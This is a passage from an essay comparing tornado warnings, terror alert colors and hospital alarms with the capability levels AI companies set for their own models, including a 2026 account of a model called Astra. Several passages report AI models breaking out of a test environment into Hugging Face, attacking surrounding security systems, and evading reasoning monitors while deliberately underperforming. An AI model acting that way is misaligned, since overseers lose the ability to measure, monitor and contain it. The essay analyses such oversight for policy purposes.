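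Their surveys also offer a rough test of whether repetition alone wears people out. People in counties with more warnings were no less likely to act, whether or not the warnings had been false. But the average county had fewer than 13 tornado warnings in five years, which is probably too few to make anyone stop noticing them. The finding is therefore weak evidence about a threat level displayed every day.

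### Why the actual and perceived ratios differ

The cry-wolf effect depends on how often people believe warnings are false, and people know very little about how often tornado warnings are. Lim and colleagues' respondents put the false alarm ratio in their area at 39 percent on average, when the actual average was about 87 percent. Their estimates were almost completely unrelated to the actual ratios in their counties. In the earlier telephone survey, 65 percent of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), though most of those areas had a false alarm ratio above 50 percent.

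One reason, as Trainor and colleagues point out, is that the Weather Service announces every warning widely but has no procedure for telling the public afterward that a warning was false, or why. Households have to judge from what they saw. If a warning ends with hail, a black sky and a fallen tree, the family in the basement may think the forecasters got it right, although it is officially a false alarm. If a tornado hits a farm 15 miles away in the same county, the warning counts as correct, but a family that saw only drizzle may think it was false.

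People also mean different things by "false alarm." When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, which is close to the official meaning. Another 35 percent described a warning that had no good basis, and a few of them spoke of forecasters lying. Some described a siren test or a malfunction, and 2 percent said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes. Someone who holds that last view could experience ten warnings with no tornado and still report no false alarms.

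People who trusted their local weather forecasters also thought false alarms were rarer. So if trusting people report fewer errors in a survey, we can't tell from that alone whether errors reduced trust or trust made people overlook errors. This is a problem for Ripberger and colleagues' chain, although their comparison with actual records helps a little.

Trainor and colleagues' main result is puzzling. The actual false alarm ratio seemed to reduce action, but the ratio people perceived did not. If false alarms work by making people believe warnings less, the perceived ratio should be the one that reduces action. Perhaps people learn from experience without being able to put a number on it, as a driver slows down at a bad junction without knowing how many accidents it has had. Perhaps local journalists and officials convey less urgency after many false alarms, and the public follows them.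 The result may also be peculiar to the 17 counties studied.

Oddly, Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have taken action. The most likely explanation may be that some people follow the weather closely, so they notice false alarms and also take shelter. Whatever the reason, the perceived false alarm ratio is a poor guide to who will ignore a warning. Lim and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke that found the opposite, that people who perceived more false alarms sheltered less.

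Lim and colleagues asked people why they had not acted on an alert, and almost three times as many said the storm was not a threat as said the alert was inaccurate. A person can believe there may be a tornado in the county and still expect it to miss the house. After a false alarm, people said they felt much more relief and gratitude than they had during the warning, and no more anger. But 44 percent expected to be more critical of the next warning, and 55 percent expected to look for more information before deciding what to do. Checking first is sensible with many dangers, but a tornado may leave people only minutes to act.

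### Experiments with false alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of false alarms and hold everything else constant. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz made the false alarm effect a research subject of its own with *Cry Wolf* (1984), a book of experiments. Breznitz varied how quickly warnings followed each other and how probable the threat was, and tried to restore credibility by explaining why an alarm had been false. Researchers still cite the book as early evidence that false alarms weaken the response to the next warning.

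In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students manage a town's roads through a series of winter nights and decide each night whether to spread salt. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the road bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so by the cost-loss rule it was worth salting whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent. A computer advised some students to salt at a 10 percent chance of frost, and others only at 20, 30 or 40 percent.

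The most cautious advice was false 68 percent of the time and the least cautious 53 percent, and students made worse decisions with either than with advice in between. But lowering the false alarm rate slightly, from 64 to 60 percent, had no significant effect on how well they decided or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved both.

The comparison is useful because a real agency could probably achieve only a small reduction of this kind by moving its trigger. Students also said they trusted the advice more when it produced fewer false alarms, but those who had the fewest didn't follow it more. So higher trust in a survey doesn't necessarily mean that people will act on a warning.

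Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, show why giving people a probability might help. Their participants played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, some saw both and some saw neither. In one version protection cost 75 tokens, so taking the risk was usually best, and a recommendation to pay worked like an alarm. Participants followed that recommendation 62 percent of the time. Those who saw the probability instead paid in 88 percent of the rounds in which they should have.

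False alarms made participants in every group less likely to follow later alarms, especially those who saw only a recommendation. Each earlier false alarm reduced their odds of following the next alarm by about 9 percent, compared with about 5 percent for participants who saw the probability of a loss. Compliance did not collapse, because participants also got better at the game with practice. A recommendation to pay sounds certain, so it looks wrong when no loss follows, whereas a forecast of an 80 percent chance of loss allows for that outcome.

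In the other version of the game, protection cost only 25 tokens, so the sensible habit was to pay every time, and the unusual advice was to take the risk. Past errors made people less willing to follow that advice too. They seem to have gone back to whatever they would have done without a forecast. A discredited scheme may therefore have trouble both alarming people and persuading them to relax after a long period of caution.

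In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained exactly how the computer worked out its recommendations. They found little evidence that this explanation could replace the probability. People apparently need to know how uncertain a particular warning is, and they can't learn that from a general account of the method.

A low probability can reassure people too much when a danger is rare and serious. In an earlier version of the road game, students who saw that the chance of frost was around 20 percent salted the roads less often than students who saw only a temperature, although salting was the better choice. Such reassurance matters most for catastrophes, where even a small chance can justify acting.

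Colors don't seem to be a good substitute for percentages. In *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment* (Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues, 2022), 489 students decided when to shelter as forecasts of 40 approaching storms changed. Those who saw a percentage understood the forecasts best, trusted them most and made the best decisions. Students trusted color codes least, and tended to overestimate the likelihood a color represented and to confuse it with the tornado's strength. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two more experiments in which numbers improved understanding and trust while colors caused misunderstandings.

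These experiments show that the cry-wolf effect exists, but they are less informative about its size outside the laboratory. The participants were students playing for small prizes or course credit, and they received dozens of warnings in under an hour. Real warnings are further apart, which gives people time to forget a false alarm, but people must do much more to respond, such as wake a child or drive an elderly parent to a shelter.

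### Missed events and near misses

Raising the threshold for warnings to avoid false alarms means missing more events, and missed events also reduce trust. Ripberger and colleagues therefore included both kinds of error in their study. A missed tornado can also kill people who would have sheltered if warned.

The Weather Service has made roughly this trade. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that forecasters had raised their threshold for warning in recent years without becoming more skillful. They issued fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave less notice of the rest. The economist Kevin Simmons, one of the two who linked false alarms to casualties, told the newspaper that having fewer false alarms had merit. But the pair's original analysis had found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties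 by about the same amount, which suggested that trading one for the other would not save lives.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency issues 100 warnings, of which 25 are followed by a tornado, and 40 percent of people shelter each time. A higher threshold for issuing warnings would remove 25 false alarms but also miss three of the tornadoes. To protect as many people as before, the share who shelter would have to rise from 40 to about 45 percent. The false alarm ratio would fall from 75 to 69 percent. If Trainor and colleagues' estimate for protective action applied to sheltering, that drop would raise the share to only about 43 percent. If Lim and colleagues are right, the share would not rise at all. The higher threshold would be worthwhile only if the cry-wolf effect on sheltering were stronger, which Trainor and colleagues' separate estimate for sheltering does not rule out,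 or if the extra false alarms were harmful in themselves.

The count of false alarms may also be misleading. *False alarms and close calls* (2007), by Barnes and colleagues, argues that the official measure doesn't represent the true number of false alarms or the skill of the forecasters. A tornado warning counts as a false alarm whether a funnel cloud stopped just short of the ground or nothing happened at all. Barnes and colleagues also question the conventional view that false alarms make people less willing to respond. Much of the older research supports their doubts. Trainor and colleagues' review cites studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect, including Dow and Cutter's 1998 work on hurricanes.

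With a hurricane, though, people can usually see why the warning was reasonable. They watch the storm on television for days, and when it turns away they know it was real and hit somebody else. A near miss might increase their respect for the next warning, or it might convince them that they are lucky. The tornado studies don't show which, because they mostly put near misses and baseless warnings in the same category. People distinguish between the two when they define a false alarm, which suggests that an agency should at least try explaining afterward what happened.

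Sirens that sound because of a technical fault are the worst case, since there is no real hazard behind them. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies below a dam and has a siren to warn residents if it fails. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that the siren has gone off falsely so many times that one resident would now wait to find out whether it was real. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming. The resident describes disbelief, but the empty site can't show that false alarms drove people away if nobody came even the first time.

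### When people turn alerts off

People who tire of phone alerts can turn them off, which they can't do with a siren. In the United States, phone owners can turn off most Wireless Emergency Alerts, the loud messages that authorities send to every phone in an area, but they can't block national ones. People who have turned off tornado warnings won't see the next one, however urgent it is, and may not remember having turned them off. Those who are only skeptical of the warnings may still look at it and notice that it is unusually urgent.

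It is easier to count the people who opt out of alerts than the people who disbelieve them, but the count doesn't show why people opted out. A person might turn off alerts because the last three were false, because one woke the baby at 3 a.m., or because they kept getting alerts meant for a county 40 miles away. The first problem calls for better forecasts, the second for a higher threshold for sending alerts at night, and the third for more precise targeting. A message about a missing child may lead someone to turn off flood alerts too if the phone's settings don't separate them clearly. An agency would need to ask people why they opted out before deciding to send fewer warnings.

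### How much fatigue the terror alerts caused

For public warnings in general, the evidence supports moderate and uneven fatigue. The strongest field evidence shows that people respond less to alerts on consecutive days, probably more because responding again is burdensome than because they trust the alerts less. Experiments show a cry-wolf effect, but the best non-experimental studies differ on whether it is large, small or absent. Habituation is the hardest to judge because none of these studies follows people who live under the same alert level for years.

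People claimed that the American color-coded terror advisory caused fatigue much more often than they measured whether it did. Shapiro and Cohen's theory that each empty alert made the next less believable is sensible, but showing that this happened would have required measuring the same response in the same people over several alerts and ruling out other reasons for a decline.

The surveys from early 2003 can't show whether the public's response faded with repeated warnings, because their questions differed from one alert to another. They also found that few households did much even then, in the second year of the scheme, so the response had little room to decline. Klick and Tabarrok's study of crime in Washington did measure behavior, but its main result is an average over four orange alerts, and it concerns police with a standing routine.

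Some people probably responded weakly because they had never understood the color scale, not because repeated warnings had worn them out. Gulacsik and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Mayhorn and others in which 58 percent of participants ranked the advisory's colors in an order different from the official one.

The decline among local officials is better documented, but it could have any of the three causes. When the Phoenix police did less in orange alerts after the first one, their chief may have stopped believing the alerts, run short of overtime money, or learned that the first response had been more than the city needed.

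## Capability levels in AI laboratories

Public fatigue matters less for the levels AI companies assign to their own models, because the people who have to respond are mostly the companies' engineers. When a model reaches a level, the company is supposed to protect it better, or hold it back until it can. In that respect the levels work more like DEFCON than like color-coded terror alerts. But unlike the Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, AI companies build the systems they are assessing and want to sell them.

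### Anthropic's levels, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on biosafety levels, which specify the locks, air filters and protective clothing a laboratory needs to handle a given microbe. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required stricter safeguards for models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it could not yet say what safeguards to require for models several generations away.

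Anthropic also hoped the levels would persuade its own staff to treat the safeguards as conditions for a launch and build them sooner, and might persuade rivals to copy the policy. Reaching a threshold would produce evidence to show governments, whose help Anthropic expected to need because it doubted that one company could meet the requirements of the highest levels alone.

At first Anthropic used the same label for models and for safeguards, so "ASL-3" could mean either a dangerous model or the protection around it. Version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, separated the two. Capability thresholds described what a model could do, and safety levels referred to sets of technical and operational measures. This was closer to the biosafety system that inspired the levels, in which microbes are sorted into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. The change also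 let Anthropic put stronger protection around a model before it knew whether the model needed it.

With version 2.0, Anthropic reported how well it had followed its rules in the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval to six months so that staff would not rush. The disclosure counts in the company's favor because outsiders could hardly have discovered a three-day delay, but doubling the time allowed after missing a deadline is a reason for concern.

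In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone with a basic technical background who wanted to make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. Programs called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers and blocked dangerous material. Stricter security protected the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic later said that the cost to its business had been reasonable.

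Eight days before the activation, Anthropic made its level 3 security standard easier to meet. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor, and it may have been, because stopping a skilled employee who already has access is very hard.

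### The rewrite of February 2026

By early 2026 Anthropic was having trouble judging whether its models had reached another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. On February 10 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

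Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its levels had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, its main example, its models pass most of the quick tests of knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't prove that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

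The second reason was politics. The US government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and an ambiguous threshold gave Anthropic a weak case for asking anyone else to act. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher levels. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which had said that a security standard meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

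The new policy still uses safety levels for the protections already in place, but Anthropic calls fixed lists of safeguards for future levels "overly rigid". The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the Risk Report with access to nearly all of the unpublished text.

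Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the original form of the 2023 promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready in time. Such a promise is most valuable when stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as its models were approaching the capability levels where it might have mattered.

Anthropic replied that it could have appeared to keep the promise by defining levels 4 and 5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed its purpose. It preferred to admit the problem before it reached those levels. It had also always described the policy as a document that would change. These points are a fair defense against the charge of deceit, but a weaker one against the charge of breaking a promise. Anthropic says it suspected in 2023 that it could not meet the later levels alone, but made the promise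 anyway in the hope that governments would be helping by then.

Anthropic's latest version is 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, so the policy has changed four times since the rewrite. One update clarified that, in the threshold for automated AI research, "doubling the rate of progress" means doubling the speed at which AI itself improves. Readers could have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much less demanding test. Another update revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A third gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, the power to approve outside reviewers and request reviews. Anthropic also restated that it is free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

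### What Anthropic's own ratings showed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses each danger separately. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for hazards such as models tampering with an organization's systems or decisions, because its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The report also disclosed two unreleased models more capable than Anthropic's strongest public one, Claude Mythos 5.

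Psychologists complained in 2002 that people understand words like "high" and "severe" differently, and the same is true of "low." The change shows which way Anthropic's opinion moved, but a reader can't tell whether the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

The August report also revealed a gap in the level 3 protections. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the classifiers were off for 11 months in exchanges with contractors who gave feedback on the models. As a result, Anthropic downgraded the verdict of its February Risk Report. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so this was probably less dangerous than leaving the filters off for everybody. But it shows that a level can be officially in force while part of its protection is missing. The public learned of this gap because Anthropic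 reported it, whereas a military commander would find one through an inspection.

In November Anthropic activated another part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish article that relays a *Financial Times* report. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticized the company for racing toward AI that can build its own successors. At the end of the month Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Its chief executive, Amodei, announced the pause in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which lists it among Anthropic's voluntary actions. The pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its duty to pause,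 and it was a smaller step than the one promised in 2023, which also covered development.

### OpenAI cuts four levels to two

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if it rated the risk medium or lower with safeguards in place. In April 2025 it removed "low" and "medium" because they had played no practical part in its work. WHO's Review Committee had likewise complained that the pandemic phases had more stages than responses.

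OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the two remaining levels in three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
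| AI research | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The levels concern only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, because it could do damage inside the company or if stolen. OpenAI had not yet worked out the safeguards for Critical models. Until it did, the rule was to "halt further development" at that level, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached it.

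OpenAI first runs automated tests that have preset warning scores. It tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since later users may find ways to get more out of it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper study by outside experts. The group recommends a decision, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

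*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objected that OpenAI had not said how confident the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a serious weakness, because almost any safeguard would qualify if the required confidence were low enough.

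OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the facts, admit the change publicly and judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and it must stay more protective than the rival. This has some logic, because protecting one model achieves less when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But it means one company's carelessness can weaken the safeguards that another company's level requires.

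OpenAI's models moved up its capability levels quickly. In June 2025 they were approaching High in biology. By December the company was planning as though each new model might reach High in cybersecurity, according to a Bloomberg brief, Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a watchdog group had accused the company of breaking its own safety commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released that month. OpenAI disputed the claim. A California law now covers such commitments, and a violation could cost millions of dollars, so the levels a company sets for itself may bind it more firmly than it intended.

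In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with the California law and European rules. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's commitments as a company controlled by a nonprofit, called the new document "watered-down". Among other things, the document leaves out the duty to stop development at Critical. If the campaign is right, OpenAI's strictest promise now has the least legal force.

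### Astra reaches the top level

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, encryption of the model's weights and tighter limits on network access. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, a program that takes actions on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the first report of the news, said the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

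OpenAI gave more detail on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a significant number of other Astra jobs while engineers moved them to safer systems. New monitoring, which can page staff to stop a job, used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of that used by the workloads it monitored.

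Not all of these measures followed from the level. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its other models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to that incident, which did not involve Astra. The level clearly led OpenAI to halt Astra work that fell short of the new rules and to monitor all of Astra's work with tools. It probably also helped to keep the largest run on hold. OpenAI had disclosed the incident only 17 days before its finding about Astra, and it might have been less strict if only one of the two had occurred.

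On September 1 OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had used the top level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In trials run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

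Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. It had concluded that the safeguards were good enough:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests disguised to get past its rules | 59% | 91.5% |
| Attacked surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard task | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI ran the second test without its normal safeguards to see what the models would do without them. It also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and built monitors that can stop the model mid-task. It warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt harmless work.

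Astra, the first model at the top level, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol, even though monitoring was among the main reasons for releasing it. OpenAI relies partly on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, including while deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI stressed that it had seen this mainly under instruction and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall.

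### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would halt development at the Critical capability level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls. On August 28 it restarted the large training run, four days before it formally rated Astra Critical.

Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the rule. OpenAI could say it specified safeguards within days, stopped whatever did not meet them and therefore had no reason to stop everything. On a stricter reading, the safeguards had to be in the framework before development continued. Not For Private Gain adopts this reading and argues that OpenAI was improvising protections "at the moment of need". It also points out that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year but had not updated it for 17 months.

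The second reading seems closer to what OpenAI wrote, since it had said it expected to update the framework first. A rule made in advance is valuable mainly because nobody with a launch date helps to write it. Still, OpenAI's practical measures were substantial, and they protected people more than an updated document with weaker measures would have. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported on September 28 that the company was still working on a framework for its training practices. The company published guidelines in the meantime, and in November its *Managing frontier AI risk* described its layers of protection from research to release.

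The companies' leaders disagreed in public about the need for a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented his company's pause as keeping an old promise to act if capabilities outstripped safety work. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who saw the pause as a good sign. She judges a pause by whether the company takes enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than by how many weeks it waits. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, and that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts last.

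### Google DeepMind's earlier warning

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company also sets alert thresholds below those levels, so that a model should trigger an alert before it becomes dangerous. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but did not reach the critical level. Google DeepMind said it was speeding up its work on safeguards because a later version might reach that level.

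This alert resembles the intermediate notice that WHO's advisers asked for in January 2020. It helps only if models improve gradually enough, because a large jump could take a model past the alert and critical levels at once. OpenAI needed just a few days of tests to conclude that Astra might have reached the top level.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic moved to level 3 and OpenAI responded to Astra when each company could no longer show that its model was safe, without waiting for proof that it was dangerous.

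The cost-loss rule supports this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying and protecting a model costs $500 million, and that a model with a dangerous ability has a 5 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm that the precautions would have prevented. The precautions are then worthwhile once the chance that the model has the ability is above 10 percent. A company that waited until it was 90 percent sure would wait far too long.

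But "cannot rule out" has no fixed probability attached. One set of managers might use the phrase at 5 percent and another only at 60. Whether a company uses it also depends on how good its tests are. If the tests are easy and outdated, every model may pass them, as Anthropic found in biology, so the trigger is always met and no longer distinguishes between models. A company that barely looks for an ability may see no reason to suspect that a model has it.

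The Hugging Face break-in shows the second danger. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that broke in were below the top level. In that sense the break-in was a missed event, though the harm fell far short of what the framework calls severe. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not running its monitors on those tests because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company later found that the safeguards it already used for public products would probably have prevented the attack.

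### Companies that rate their own products

At Whakaari, a government institute set the alert level and private companies sold the tours. An AI company both rates the danger and sells the product. Like a boat operator deciding whether to cancel a trip, it loses money by being cautious, while other people would bear most of the harm. It will tend to act too late even if everyone involved is honest, because uncertain evidence leaves much room for judgment.

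Both companies nevertheless did things that cost them money, which is better evidence of commitment than any statement in a policy. OpenAI spoke of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

It is not conclusive, though, because a high rating can also be good advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue. A company that announces its model can break into almost anything also gives customers a reason they might want to buy it for defense. People can therefore suspect a company of overstating the danger or of understating it, just as they accused officials who issued color-coded terror alerts of first warning too much and later warning too little.

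Britain gave the decision to analysts who had nothing to gain from it. AI companies have only partly done this. Anthropic's outside reviewers comment on its reasoning but don't set the level. OpenAI's board committee can delay a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally asked for delays twice. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the committee consists of part-time directors and has no publicly known staff. Nobody outside OpenAI has said whether the committee was involved in the decisions on Astra.

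### Levels that change as models approach them

Several revisions came when a model was at a threshold or close to one:

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows the list of insiders that level 3 security must stop | It was eight days from activating level 3 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops fixed safeguards for future levels | Two weeks earlier it had found a research threshold hard to rule out |
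| August 2026 | OpenAI says it will revise its framework | Eleven days earlier it had been unable to rule out Critical for Astra |

Revising a threshold as a model approaches it can have an innocent explanation, because companies write thresholds before they have seen the models and the flaws appear only when a model gets close. OpenAI's revision also came with stricter controls, so it did more than raise the threshold. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of most versions of its policy, whereas WHO published none when it edited its web page in May 2009.

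The timing of these changes still weakens the levels as promises. WHO had released a draft of its new phases months before the first known cases of H1N1, and this was its best defense against the charge that it rewrote the rules for one virus. Neither AI company has that defense. A simple remedy would be to apply looser rules only to models whose training starts after the change, so that no company could relax a standard for a model it had already tested. Stricter rules could take effect at once.

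### A top level with no way down

Pandemics end and volcanoes go quiet, but a model doesn't become less capable, and its successors are usually more capable. If OpenAI's next models also rate Critical in cybersecurity, staff will soon be unable to use the level to tell which of them is more dangerous, and there is no higher level to move to. The terror advisory lost much of its meaning in the same way by staying at yellow, which is only the middle of its scale.

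OpenAI restarted its training run and released Astra once it was satisfied with the safeguards, but it left the rating at Critical. This makes more sense if Critical is a permanent set of working conditions, like the rules of a laboratory that handles Ebola, than if it is an alarm. People can't treat every day as an emergency, but they can follow demanding rules for years if the rules are part of the job.

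Astra's level could fall in one case, because OpenAI defines Critical partly by what a model can do to well-protected systems. If defenders used Astra to find and repair most of the flaws in those systems, it might no longer be able to break into many of them. Attackers would have newer models by then, so Astra might drop below Critical without the world becoming any safer. A model's biology level can't fall this way, because OpenAI measures its help at High against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

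### Where the comparison fails

The older schemes warn of dangers that their operators did not create. Volcanologists can't prevent an eruption, but an AI company can decide not to train or release a model, so the level it assigns is partly a decision about how much danger there will be.

The accuracy of capability levels is also hard to check. Winson and colleagues could compare volcano alerts with the dates of 194 eruptions, but a capability level doesn't forecast a particular event and has no end date. If Astra never causes a disaster, that might be because the safeguards worked, because nobody capable tried to misuse it, or because the rating was too high. Terrorism alerts have the same problem, but attacks are frequent enough to count. By OpenAI's definition, the relevant events involve thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so waiting for even one to test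 the ratings would be unacceptable.

Another difference from viruses and volcanoes is that a model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. OpenAI found that when testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors noticing. A low reading from a seismometer may be wrong, but not because the volcano produced it deliberately.

A DEFCON order applies to all the forces it is meant for, but each AI company's level binds only that company. OpenAI's pause did not slow its competitors, and Anthropic had said days earlier that it saw no need for a pause.

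## Alarms that staff must answer: hospitals and AI incident escalation

A capability level can stay in force for as long as a company uses a model. But staff must also respond to individual events, such as a model trying to reach a server it has no permission to use, and they may have only minutes to decide how. Escalation means passing a concern to people with more authority, or to outside bodies, under a set rule. AI companies have only recently begun to publish such rules, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Hospitals have much longer experience with alarms that trained staff must answer.

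### Alarms in intensive care

A monitor beside an intensive care bed sounds an alarm when the patient's heart rate, blood pressure or oxygen level crosses a preset limit. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* counted 600,452 monitor alarms in one unit in 31 days, with an average of 20 beds occupied. That is an average of one alarm per bed every 88 seconds. Staff acted on 5 percent of them, or about one alarm per bed every half hour.

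Some of the other 95 percent may have been accurate. A patient's blood pressure can cross the limit for a few seconds and recover before anyone reaches the bed. Researchers therefore ask whether an alarm was "actionable". Under the international standard cited in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, an alarm is actionable if staff should act within a certain time to keep the patient from getting worse. Alarms caused by a slipped sensor or by a correct but harmless reading are not actionable.

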